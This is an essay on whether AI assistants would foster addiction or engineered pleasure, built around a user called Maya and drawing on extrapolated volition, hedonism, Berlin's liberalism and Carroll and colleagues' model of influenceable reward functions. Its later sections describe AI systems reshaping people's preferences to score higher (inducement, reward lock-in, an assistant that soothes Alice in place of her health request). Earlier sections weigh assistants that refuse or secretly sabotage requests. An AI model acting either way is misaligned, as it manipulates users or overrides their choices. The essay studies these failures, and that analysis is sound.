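Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The third condition matters most for addiction. In one of his examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes is never a reason to kill. The AI works out that a Fred with less hatred would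 be horrified by the plan, and concludes that murdering Steve is not part of his volition. It could treat a craving in the same way, by working out what the addict would want if the craving were weaker. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI might judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, and so wouldn't go looking for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

Three quantities limit how far the AI should trust its results. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the conclusion is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. Yudkowsky wanted all three to weaken a "do this" conclusion much faster than a "don't do that" conclusion. If our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons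 we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Under this rule, the AI would need far more evidence to put people on a pleasure machine than to keep them off one. This safeguard is uncertain, however, because Yudkowsky decided before he finished the essay that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting design.

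Muehlhauser and Helm reach a similar proposal by asking what a very powerful machine would do with simpler goals. A machine told to maximise human pleasure might alter our brains so that lying still on the ground felt as good as anything can. A machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires might do much the same, because people's desires are inconsistent and conflict with those of others, and rewiring everyone to want to lie on the ground would be easier than building a world that suited them all. They recommend giving the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. They ask whether a person who could choose their own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream.

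They also suggest that an AI might distinguish between two of the brain's systems for valuing things. One uses a model of the world to guide deliberate action, while the other, which is cruder, repeats whatever was rewarded before. If the deliberate system is more consistent, an AI might recover a person's real preferences from it and treat the rest of their behaviour as interference. This idea is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' two selves, and is equally speculative as a description of what anyone truly wants.

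Asking people directly also has problems. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Maya's reasons for choosing the cello at breakfast might be no more reliable.

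### Judging the machine beforehand

The pleasure machine seems especially difficult for all these theories, because anyone connected to it would be delighted to be there. Tomasik (2014) argues that people refuse such a machine because they judge it by the values they hold before entering. He describes a version of Nozick's machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy, when they were not.

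Tomasik writes a parent's values as a sum in which the parent's own happiness has full weight and each child's has half. Suppose the parent's happiness is 6 out of 10 and two children are each at 8. The total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. In a pleasure-maximising machine, the parent would rise to 10, but the neglected children would fall to 2, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the parent refuses. Once inside, the parent would believe that the children were also at 10, for a total of 20. Tomasik thinks any intelligent agent will usually make this calculation before it acts, though he calls the argument speculative.

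*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* reports that most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life. One reader objected in response that such statements are nearly worthless as predictions, and that the streets would be deserted if the machine were easy to get. Both could be right, in which case an AI that served reflective preferences would have to treat the refusal as what people wish, and their use of the machine as a failure to live up to that wish.

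Judging by present values can also be too conservative. Heathwood gives the example of someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it. Their present desires make the usual dinner the better choice, which seems wrong. Like Parfit, he therefore thinks we should judge each possible life by the desires the person would have in it.

Heathwood applies this view to a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with a career that bores you and friends you wouldn't choose. You can never go back, but a drug will gradually make you want all of it, and you will end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you had stayed. Heathwood believes he would be better off accepting, but he says he would refuse and doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

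An AI that served his interests, as he sees them, would try to get him to take the drug, while one that respected his wishes would leave him as he is. The AI that respected his wishes could still offer him the new cuisine, because people often want to discover new tastes but seldom want someone to replace all the tastes they have. Maya might be glad to learn to like opera but appalled by a pill that made her like nothing but videos.

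### Who is doing the reflecting

The philosopher David Sobel (1994) calls the whole approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limitations these theories idealise away play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value things. Maya may like the cello partly because it is difficult and she has few free evenings. A Maya who knew everything and could master any instrument instantly might not care about it at all, and it isn't obvious why the real Maya should take her advice.

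*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) raises a related problem about choosing between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one, or a life in the arts and one in business. Living either life would make us a different person, with different loves and hates, and we would come to value some of what we had chosen. After ten years, Maya the cellist and Maya the viewer might each be glad she wasn't the other. This is troubling because of the intuition, described in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that we shouldn't judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own.

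The best reply is that an AI rarely needs to extrapolate so far. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend should stop at conclusions the friend would readily agree with, partly because people are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for the other person's own good. To advise Maya about tonight, her assistant only needs to work out what she would want if she remembered how the last thirty evenings went. An unwilling smoker has already reflected on his habit himself. But this reply doesn't settle whether anyone should accept a lifetime of maximal pleasure, because that choice is far from anything people have experienced.

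A person may also need to experience a pleasure to be fully informed about it. Some versions of the theory require the idealised person to have experienced every life open to her, so if Maya had never felt the wire, she would be no better qualified to reject it than Heathwood's diner is to reject the new cuisine. But trying a pleasure might change the person judging it. Someone who takes heroin learns how it feels but may also acquire a craving, which is not information. An AI could give more weight to people who had tried a pleasure without coming to crave it, if there are any. Nobody knows whether a person could feel the wire at full strength and still judge it calmly.

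Maya's preference might also depend on the order in which she tries things. If she spent a year with the wire and then took up the cello, the cello might seem dull, whereas after ten years of playing she might find the wire empty. Her memory could be wiped between the two, but she would need both memories back to compare them, and the more intense one might overwhelm the other. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition would have a large spread. He thought that an AI facing too much spread and muddle should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. That would keep it from wiring anybody up because one ordering happened to favour the wire, but it would also withhold pleasures that people would have been right to accept.

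Yudkowsky has a more general answer to people who fear that humanity's extrapolated wishes would turn out badly. If they picture the outcome and say "Yuck", the AI extrapolates that reaction too. Disgust at a world of wireheads would therefore count, though it might not prevail. Yudkowsky also says that something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800, including many who opposed slavery. Some of today's disgust at artificial pleasure may be a prejudice that better-informed people would drop.

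Tomasik doubts that there is a single answer for the AI to find. He sees a person as a "thousand shards of desire" and thinks any way of dividing moral weight among them is arbitrary. He cares most about something close to felt experience, so his weighting would probably favour the pleasure machine more than Parfit's would. If he is right, the AI's designers have to choose how to combine the shards, and their choice may determine whether the AI would addict people.

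These objections are strongest for flawless technology that nobody has tried. They are much weaker in the ordinary case, where someone has had a habit for years, has thought about it and wants to stop.

### What it would do for Maya

Yudkowsky lists several ways a helper could respond when Fred asks for the wrong box, including advising him, letting him look inside both boxes, destroying the wrong one, secretly moving the diamond, and letting him learn from his mistake. Maya's assistant has similar options at nine o'clock. It could remind her of the cello, show her how she has spent the month, refuse to make the video, secretly make it dull, or play it and say nothing.

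Reminding her and showing her the record are the safest options, because the assistant may be wrong about what she would want, and both let her correct it. Refusing or cheating would make sense only if she had agreed beforehand, as people do when they ask a friend to hide the biscuits. So the assistant would do better to raise the subject at breakfast. If she says she still wants to play, they might agree on half an hour of practice before any video, and videos that end at an easy place to stop.

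On some evenings she will ask to drop the rule. She may have a good reason, such as having just worked a double shift, or she may just be craving a video. The assistant could make an exception and mention it the next morning. If she has asked for twenty-five exceptions in thirty days, either the rule doesn't suit her or the craving is stronger than she thought, and she is the best person to say which. If she looks at the record and decides that the cello was a whim, the assistant ought to make the videos and make them well. Yudkowsky advises that once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

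He doesn't extend this to a machine that can grant any wish. He thinks a genie that explained why a wish was deadly and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer. If Maya asked for a wire in her head, her assistant would be closer to the genie than to the friend. She could not know what the wire would be like, however calmly she had thought about it, and once the current was on she might never want to reconsider.

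## The case that engineered pleasure could be good for people

If Maya's assistant refused to arrange the wire, it would protect her from a serious risk, but it might also deny her the best thing that could ever happen to her. Hedonists think pleasure is what makes a life go well, so they would want a strong reason for withholding so much of it. Liberals in Mill's tradition think an adult may decide how to spend her evenings and what to do to her own brain, even if she decides badly. A person can accept either argument without accepting the other.

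### Why pleasure might be all that matters

Few philosophers now defend hedonism. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, attributes its decline to Nozick's experience machine and to an older complaint that hedonism is a philosophy fit for swine. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for any being, and that it is good only because it is pleasant.

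Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, supports the view that engineered pleasure could be good for people by arguing that nothing can benefit or harm them unless it changes how their experiences feel. He reasons that if fame could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could benefit them after death. Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson longed for recognition and became enormously famous after they died, yet most of us still think their lives were unfortunate. Bramble concludes that their posthumous fame didn't benefit them, but he admits that the argument isn't decisive, because posthumous benefits might exist but be small.

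If he is right, the cello is good for Maya only because of how it feels to play, to improve and to remember having played. Scales are dull, and it may be years before she plays anything she enjoys as much as tonight's video, so a hedonist would not assume that the cello is better for her than the videos.

One objection to hedonism, the complaint about swine, is that it ranks some dismal lives too highly. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined Porky, a man who spends many happy years having sex with pigs and has no friends, no knowledge and no other pleasures. A wirehead, who gets pleasure from a wire in the brain, has a similar life. Suppose the wire gives 10 units of pleasure a day and an ordinary life averages 3. Over fifty years, the wirehead's pleasure adds up to 182,500 units and the ordinary person's to 54,750.

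Bramble thinks a pleasure that only repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, so he rejects adding pleasures up in this way. The first hour on the wire might add a good deal, but the ten-thousandth would add nothing if it felt the same. He also thinks the pleasures we notice most easily may not be the greatest. Bodily pleasures come on suddenly and in a particular part of the body, whereas those of love, learning and art build up slowly and take our minds off ourselves. An AI that relied on what people reported feeling from minute to minute might therefore give them plenty of the lesser pleasures and few of the greater ones.

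On this view, Maya's videos do her good if they keep showing her something new, and very little if they repeat earlier ones with superficial changes. Even the repetitive ones may be useful, because Bramble accepts that familiar pleasures relax and restore people. A serious problem for his theory is that it treats pain the same way as pleasure, so a thousand identical migraines would in themselves make a life no worse than one. A hedonist who can't believe that can go back to adding up pleasures, but will then find it hard to explain why the wire isn't better than almost any life people now lead.

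### How a hedonist answers Nozick

Most hedonists accept that plugging into Nozick's experience machine would be best for a person, and attribute our reluctance to bias. People may doubt that the machine would work, be disgusted by it, or simply prefer the life they have. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, suggests that our feelings about the machine may become less negative once we have the details that would make our practical worries irrelevant. Experiments have since given some reason to distrust people's answers about the machine.

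In an interview in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), David Pearce, who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, offers a test for this bias. He asks us to imagine meeting an alien civilisation that has got rid of suffering and lives in lifelong bliss. He doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would urge the aliens to bring suffering back. If we wouldn't, we may be attached to our own suffering because we are used to it. The test works less well for the machine, since people could want the aliens to stay happy and still want them to live in the real world.

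Bramble is not satisfied with the appeal to bias either. When he sets his fears aside and thinks only about what would be good for him, plugging in still seems worse than some of the alternatives. He suggests that Nozick's machine might leave out some pleasures, especially those of long-term love and friendship. People who don't love us get small things wrong. They are too patient or not patient enough, or they miss the moment to comfort us, and we can feel the lack for years without knowing why. Bramble doubts that even a troupe of excellent actors could keep up the pretense of love. He points out that many people would happily enter a machine with their friends, or enter alone if they had no friends to leave.

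Bramble concedes that if a machine could work out exactly how a loving person behaves, plugging in would be best. He also describes a machine that would give you precisely the experiences you would have had outside it, and thinks you would lose nothing by entering. So his disagreement with Nozick is partly about what machines can do. A reviewer suggested to him that the artificial woman in the film *Ex Machina* gives the hero the pleasures of love, but Bramble thought they were closer to lust and awe. AI companions have become far better at conversation since he wrote that in 2016. If one of them could give Maya everything she gets from a close friend, Bramble's only remaining reason to prefer the friend would be whatever the friend gained from the friendship.

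Crisp thinks the objection is a distraction. He imagines a machine whose users all share one virtual world. People there make choices, form friendships and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning, skill and nerve as the real one. Such a life includes most of what hedonism's critics say a life of pleasure lacks, and Crisp finds it "hard to see why being in the real world matters". One reader replied that a good life depends on truth, so people would at least have to be able to find out that their world was virtual. An AI could easily make that possible.

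Crisp's machine makes virtual lives look much better, but it does little to support maximising pleasure. If Maya took up the cello there, she would really be learning to play, and she would have to practise her scales, which a machine designed only for pleasure would leave out.

### Pleasure without craving

Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, wants to make people far happier without wiring up their brains. He thinks that a rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation is driven by wanting rather than liking, and calls it "urgently miserable". He would instead use genetic changes to raise the level around which a person's mood varies. In the interview with Raal, he pictures today's feelings as running from −10 to +10 and those of his redesigned people from +70 to +100. They would still have better and worse days, and so reasons to do one thing rather than another.

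To show that this is possible, Pearce points to people who are naturally cheerful nearly all the time and still work, think and love. He also warns of the opposite failure, in which engineers raise liking and destroy wanting, leaving people content but with no motive to do anything. But he is more confident than his evidence justifies, because the existence of very cheerful people hardly shows that anyone could safely be several times happier than the happiest person alive.

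For a hedonist, then, craving without enjoyment is a loss, as it was for the cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they couldn't feel. Maya's assistant should therefore consider how much she enjoys the videos and ignore how often she asks for them, so it has no hedonist reason to make another if they bore her.

But suppose she adores them, can't stop, and would get less pleasure from anything else. Most people would still call that an addiction if it went against her considered wishes, but a hedonist would object only to its side effects. Bramble holds that a pleasure can be good even for people who wish they didn't have it. His example is a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles and is horrified to find himself enjoying *Please Please Me*. Bramble thinks the song has made the man's life better in one respect, though he adds that this would not make it right to force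 pleasures on people. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for us, so an AI that respects wishes needs another principle for deciding when to leave us alone.

### The right to choose an empty pleasure

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished negative freedom, roughly how many doors other people leave open to you, from positive freedom, which is being master of your own life. He valued both, but pointed out that people have often used the idea of positive freedom to control others. If the free Maya is the rational one who wants to play the cello, then anyone who claims to speak for her can overrule the Maya on the sofa and tell her that she is freer for it. Berlin wrote that this leads to the better educated using compulsion to "rationalise the irrational section of society" (quoted in TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty*).

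An AI that worked out what people would want on reflection could easily make this mistake. It would know more about Maya than any government ever knew about a citizen, and she might have no way to check its account of her better self. Berlin cites Mill's view that the only freedom worth the name is "pursuing our own good in our own way". Mill also held that people do less harm by ignoring advice and making mistakes than is done by letting others force them into what those others think good. Berlin adds that anyone who blocks every door but one in front of a man, however noble the view beyond it, forgets that the man has a life of his own to live. An assistant that helped Maya only with the cello would be doing this on a small scale.

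Berlin also thinks that Mill confused the claim that interference is bad in itself with the claim that freedom produces critical, original and independent people. The second claim does little to defend Maya's videos, since nobody expects them to make her more original. So the liberal case for leaving her alone has to rest on the first, which also protects pastimes that do nothing for her character.

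The case doesn't extend to an AI that gets people addicted. Berlin distinguishes being unable to do something from being unfree. If Maya found that she couldn't stop watching, and nobody had brought this about, she would have a problem, but nobody would be oppressing her. That would change if a company had designed the videos to be hard to stop, because for Berlin oppression depends on the part other people play in frustrating someone's wishes, whether or not they intend it. A liberal would object to an assistant that did the same, or that hid from her how many evenings she had spent watching.

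It is hard to decide when a desire amounts to compulsion. Liberals who count every strong craving as compulsion will end up overruling people for the sake of a "real self", as Berlin feared, while those who count none will defend selling heroin to people desperate to quit. A reasonable test is whether Maya can stop when she has an ordinary reason to, such as a friend at the door. If she can, her request at nine is her own, and the assistant should respect it even if it thinks a wiser Maya would ask for something else.

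The argument is also weaker in her case than it first looks, because she asked for help with the cello too, and that wish was her own. Liberals can object if the assistant withholds the video, but they have no reason to object to a reminder, which still lets her choose either the video or the cello.

### Children, work and public life

Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, and extreme pleasure could cause a lot of it. In an essay on the social dangers of wireheading, Turchin and a co-author quote a 1986 medical report about a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She is only one patient, and the electrode was not meant to give her pleasure, but a parent with a better device might well do the same.

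Hedonists have to take this seriously too, because they think pleasure is what is good for each person, including a neglected child. Pearce calls it morally repugnant to slip into Nozick's machine while the world has such serious problems. "We ought to fix the world first," he tells Raal, and after that he would love to enter such a machine in old age.

If Maya has nobody to look after and gets to work on time, other people have little reason to complain. But if she has a four-year-old to put to bed, an assistant could fairly withhold the video until he is asleep, and a liberal would not object.

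Turchin worries more about what happens when millions of people make the same choice. Pleasure technology keeps getting stronger and cheaper, and AI can tune it to each user. Some of it may spread as pure knowledge, which police can't seize at a border. People who have lost their jobs to machines and live on a basic income will have time to fill. They may gradually stop working, having children and looking after their health, until society starts to fail.

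This can happen without any one person doing noticeable harm. In a town of 1,000 people with 600 workers, one worker leaving for the machine makes almost no difference. If 300 leave, each remaining worker has to support twice as many people as before.

Turchin thinks the most dangerous technology would look harmless at first and do its damage slowly, since nearly everybody already knows to avoid heroin. By that standard, made-to-order videos may be a greater danger than a wire in the brain, which requires surgery and frightens people. But the essay also gives several reasons to doubt that the result would be catastrophic. Most people never try hard drugs, though they could get them. Tastes differ, so a whole population is unlikely to take up one pleasure at once, especially when there are many to choose from. Natural selection would also favour people who resist, since, as Tomasik notes,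 those who care only about their next hit are less likely to pass on their genes. However, selection takes many generations, and the technology could spread in a decade or two. Turchin thinks wireheading is very unlikely to cause extinction directly and could at most contribute to a collapse that also had other causes.

This argument is a chain of plausible steps, with no measurements of how much work or parenting people give up. It also overlooks the likely reply that an AI able to build such machines could probably grow the food and run the power stations too, making up for the town's missing workers. But the town would still lose them as citizens, because people who spend their days in bliss don't vote or read the news, and they would be badly placed to notice if the AI began to do a poor job of keeping them alive.

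### Choices that are hard to undo

Liberals don't think anyone should stop people from making irreversible choices such as having children, emigrating or getting sterilised. So the fact that Maya might never stop using the wire is not enough reason to forbid it. But a person who has a child still has many choices to make, whereas Maya would have none if the wire took away her ability to want anything else. Berlin says of liberty in general that "total self-surrender is self-defeating", and a liberal could allow nearly every pleasure but forbid a wire that had this effect.

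People could be allowed to try the machine and then leave. Turchin cites Taylor, who favours cheap and safe wireheading but would set a legal limit on its strength and switch it off from time to time, so that users don't keep turning it up. Taylor also warns that too much regulation would create a black market. Turchin adds that the pleasure should stop increasing beyond a certain dose, so that users aren't tempted to go higher.

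An off switch may not be enough. According to Turchin, intense stimulation can dull a person's response to everything else, and even one very strong experience may leave a memory that they keep trying to relive. Although her device was fully reversible, the woman with the electrode kept wanting it. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back.

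A trial would therefore have to test the person as well as the machine. Maya could start with an hour at a weak setting, agree in advance to a month without it, and rate her meals, her friends and her cello before and after. A month without the videos would be easy, because she would miss very little. With the wire, the month without it would be more informative than the hour of use. If she enjoyed her ordinary pleasures as much as before and could easily do without the wire, a hedonist and a liberal would both let her have more. If she had spent the month waiting to use it again, the liberal would doubt that her next request was free, and the hedonist would ask whether she had enjoyed the hour as much as she now wanted another.

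## The case that there is no fixed answer: an AI can change what people want

A trial of the wire works well only if Maya judges it by the same standards before and after. If an hour of it changed what she cares about, she might disagree with her earlier self about whether the trial was a success. An AI that respected her wishes would then have to choose between two sets of wishes, one of which it had helped to create.

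Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that telling an AI to satisfy someone's preferences is an incomplete instruction if those preferences can change. Their first example is Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

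So far, Alice's problem is the same as Maya's, with food instead of videos. But suppose the assistant was trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It ignores her first request and helps her feel comfortable with her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, although she might have been horrified by it when she made that request.

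Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, had already warned in 2019 that an AI built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make people easier to satisfy. This makes addiction a particular danger, because someone who wants only another hour of video each night is easier to satisfy than someone who wants to play the cello well. The aspiring cellist needs years of help and may never be content.

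### A model in which wishes can change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step and stays the same throughout. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total score.

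Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, written θ, which covers everything about a person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which is the score a person in state θ gives when the AI takes action a in state s and state s′ follows. The AI's actions can change the person as well as the world:

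T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′. Different versions of the person can now give the same evening different scores. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he changes back if the AI stops. Each step with conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original standards and 100 by his new ones, while each step without them scores 10 by his original standards and −100 by his new ones.

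Suppose the AI scores each step by the standards Bob has when the step begins. Over ten steps the totals are:

Always show him conspiracies: −100 + (9 × 100) = 800

Always leave him alone: 10 × 10 = 100

So the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. It would do this on any plan longer than two steps. On a two-step plan it would leave him alone, because that would score 20 and changing him would score 0.

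The same numbers can apply to an addictive pleasure. In an example that is not from the paper, a headband gives Maya an hour of intense pleasure. She has never worn it and doesn't want to depend on it, so she scores an evening with it at −100 and an ordinary evening at 10. After one evening with it, she scores each further evening with it at 100 and each evening without it at −100. Over ten evenings, her assistant would get 800 by giving her the headband and 100 by leaving her alone. Like Parfit's daily injection, the headband scores well because it creates a strong wish and then satisfies it. The assistant doesn't need to be told that pleasure is good or that it should addict anyone.

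A third story has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and objects. Many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think it should nudge Diana, or will at least be unsure. But any rule based only on the numbers must give the same answer for Bob, Diana and Maya. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right behaviour, it may not be identifiable from the structure of a problem.

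A programmer could add the facts that distinguish the cases, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. But someone would have to decide which facts to add, and a general assistant will face far more situations than anyone can label in advance.

### Moment by moment, at the start or at the end

The AI's choice depends on which version of the person does the scoring. For ten evenings with Maya's headband, the totals are:

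| Whose standards count | Headband every evening | No headband |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's at each moment | 800 | 100 |
| Maya's at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Maya's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

If each moment is scored by the standards of the person living through it, the AI gains by moving people into whatever state gives the highest scores, a problem called inducement. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time score moments in roughly this way. One might reply that if the scores are right, changing Bob is best because he gains far more than he loses, and a hedonist could say the same about Maya.

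That reply assumes that scores from different moments can be added up, that 100 means the same to both versions of Bob, and that neither version exaggerates. If the original Bob knew how the AI added up the scores, he could rate the first exposure at −900 instead of −100, and the total for changing him would fall from 800 to 0. The new Bob could then rate each later step at 200, which would raise the total to 900, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating. The hedonist's version avoids this problem only if the AI can measure pleasure directly, and Maya's 100 might reflect how badly she wants the headband rather than how much she enjoys it.

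Judging outcomes by people's initial preferences protects Maya from the headband, but it would not protect someone who was already wearing one when the AI arrived. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that follows his initial preferences keeps him one, and if he happens to give up his conspiracy theories, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and so encourages them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he may repeat the preferences that the chatbot has kept in place.

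An AI that goes by people's initial preferences can also turn them into people who hate the result. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. Left alone, he never gets round to it. His AI could push him into it, but once he is a poet he dislikes the life, which the example scores at −10 a step. By his initial preferences, the AI should still make him a poet and keep him one. Similarly, if a nineteen-year-old longed for a pleasure-giving wire in her brain, her assistant might keep the current on after she came to hate it, because she had once wanted it so much.

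Scoring by final standards has some appeal because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it also gives the AI the most freedom to manufacture consent, since a person's earlier objections don't count once they have dropped them. Even after a single evening, Maya would score it at 100 by her new standards, against 10 for an ordinary evening. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles this objective because it rewards anything that makes a person approve afterwards.

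A single reward function can treat the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, but somebody must first choose how to score a whole history. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a function always exists once that choice is made. The most natural such function scores each step by the person's state at that step, which is the moment-by-moment rule that addicted Maya.

### Eight rules and three people

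Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, including the three above. The table gives their results for Bob before he has seen any conspiracies, Derek before he has written any poetry, and Diana on the couch.

| Notion | What the AI goes by | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standards at each moment | Changes him | Leaves him | Nudges her |
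| Final reward | Their standards at the end | Changes him | Changes him | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | Their standards at the start | Leaves him | Changes him | Leaves her |
| Natural shifts | The standards they would have had without the AI | Leaves him | Changes him | Leaves her |
| Constrained real-time | Their standards at each moment, but the AI may not alter how these develop | Leaves him | Leaves him | Leaves her |
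| Myopic reward | Their standards now, for the next step only | Leaves him | Changes him | Leaves her |
| Privileged reward | One set of standards chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set of standards they could come to have | Leaves him | Leaves him | Leaves her |

ParetoUD is short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. The AI may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no change could improve for one version without making it worse for another. This gives each version of Maya a veto, so the assistant never offers her the headband.

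The two rules that leave both Bob and Derek alone also leave Diana on the couch. A therapist or teacher who followed either rule would often have to do nothing, because much of their job is to change people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

ParetoUD isn't perfectly safe either. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and so drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, and so does the rule that follows his initial preferences. They admit the example is a little implausible and mark the result as hard to judge.

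Someone who believes in reflective preferences will say the answer is in the row for privileged reward, which includes Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody has access to such ideal standards. An AI could try to infer them from biased behaviour, but learning people's biases and wishes together is impossible in general. It could instead try to get people into an ideal state of mind and ask them, but nobody can reach that state.

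An AI might not need to work out Maya's wishes exactly if she says, month after month, that she doesn't want the headband. The objection is more serious if her answer depends on what she has already tried, because the AI's earlier choices would then determine that answer.

The cases are toy examples with invented numbers. They prove that each rule can fail, which is all Carroll and colleagues claim for them, but they don't show how easily an AI could change a real person's wishes.

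### How one evening can create a desire

Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes how a single experience could do what the headband does. The essay is about brain-like AI systems, but many of its examples are human. In Byrnes's account, two learning processes run constantly in a person's brain. One learns how the world works, and the other adjusts what the person wants based on how rewarding things turn out to be. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, your beliefs change but your desires don't. If you try a new activity and find it very pleasant, you will gain a desire to do it again.

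An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, pictures the second process as a little demon that edits an agent's desires. Suppose the agent's desire for something is 10 points, but the reward for getting it is −5. The demon notices the gap and turns the desire down. It would turn the desire up if the reward were higher than expected. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it gives the credit to whatever the agent is thinking about then.

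This would explain why a person can know that a wire in the brain would feel wonderful and still have no urge to get one. Learning that certain brain signals produce pleasure doesn't make those signals attractive. A child learns early to want sweets, and that desire already predicts the reward well, so the demon has no surprise left to credit to anything else. The wire would become attractive once the person had tried it and found the reward far greater than expected.

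*AGI and Wireheading*, a post on an online forum, makes the same point more dramatically. It says that before someone first uses the wire, its pull is indirect and theoretical, and a concern such as neglecting their family can outweigh it. Afterwards, the thought of the wire constantly comes to mind, and the post says this is when people become addicted. That claim is too strong for existing drugs, as Robinson and Berridge's figures for heroin show. Nobody knows whether a stronger pleasure would hook a larger share of people.

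Byrnes avoids cigarettes for this reason and calls the strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration". Smoking might suit him once he had the desire for it, but he doesn't want to acquire that desire. An AI that offered people a taste of everything to learn what they like would defeat this strategy. If it slipped the headband onto Maya while she slept, it would accurately measure a desire she had deliberately avoided acquiring.

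People can also protect bad desires by refusing experiences that might change them. Someone who watches videos all day might refuse to spend a week at a friend's house in case she enjoyed it and no longer wanted to stay at home. From the outside, her refusal looks like a refusal to try smoking, and an AI would need a view about which desires are worth protecting before it could treat the two refusals differently.

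People don't protect all their desires equally. In the earlier essay, Byrnes says he would not mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. In the later one, a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament refuses a drug or meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He might be happier, but he would stop campaigning. Yet people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades and think they have grown wiser. Byrnes notes the cynical view that they are just rationalising changes they had no choice about.

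### Planning less far ahead

One proposed remedy is to shorten the AI's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. An assistant that considers only this evening has no incentive to cultivate tastes whose benefits come next month. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps in two ways but does harm in another.

A short planning horizon helps because some kinds of influence take many steps, and an AI that plans only a few steps ahead in training can't learn them. Influence also often lowers the score at first, and on a two-step plan, changing Bob isn't worth the initial loss of 100. But the paper also proves that in a simple class of problems, where a person can change only once and can't change back, a moment-by-moment AI with a long enough horizon will always change them if that would raise their average score afterwards. Maya's average approaches 100 an evening with the headband,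 compared with 10 without it, so a companion for life has more reason to addict her than an assistant hired for the weekend.

The harm comes from influence that brings an immediate gain but a larger loss later. Clickbait gets a good reaction at first but leaves users disillusioned, so a system that optimises only for the next step will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

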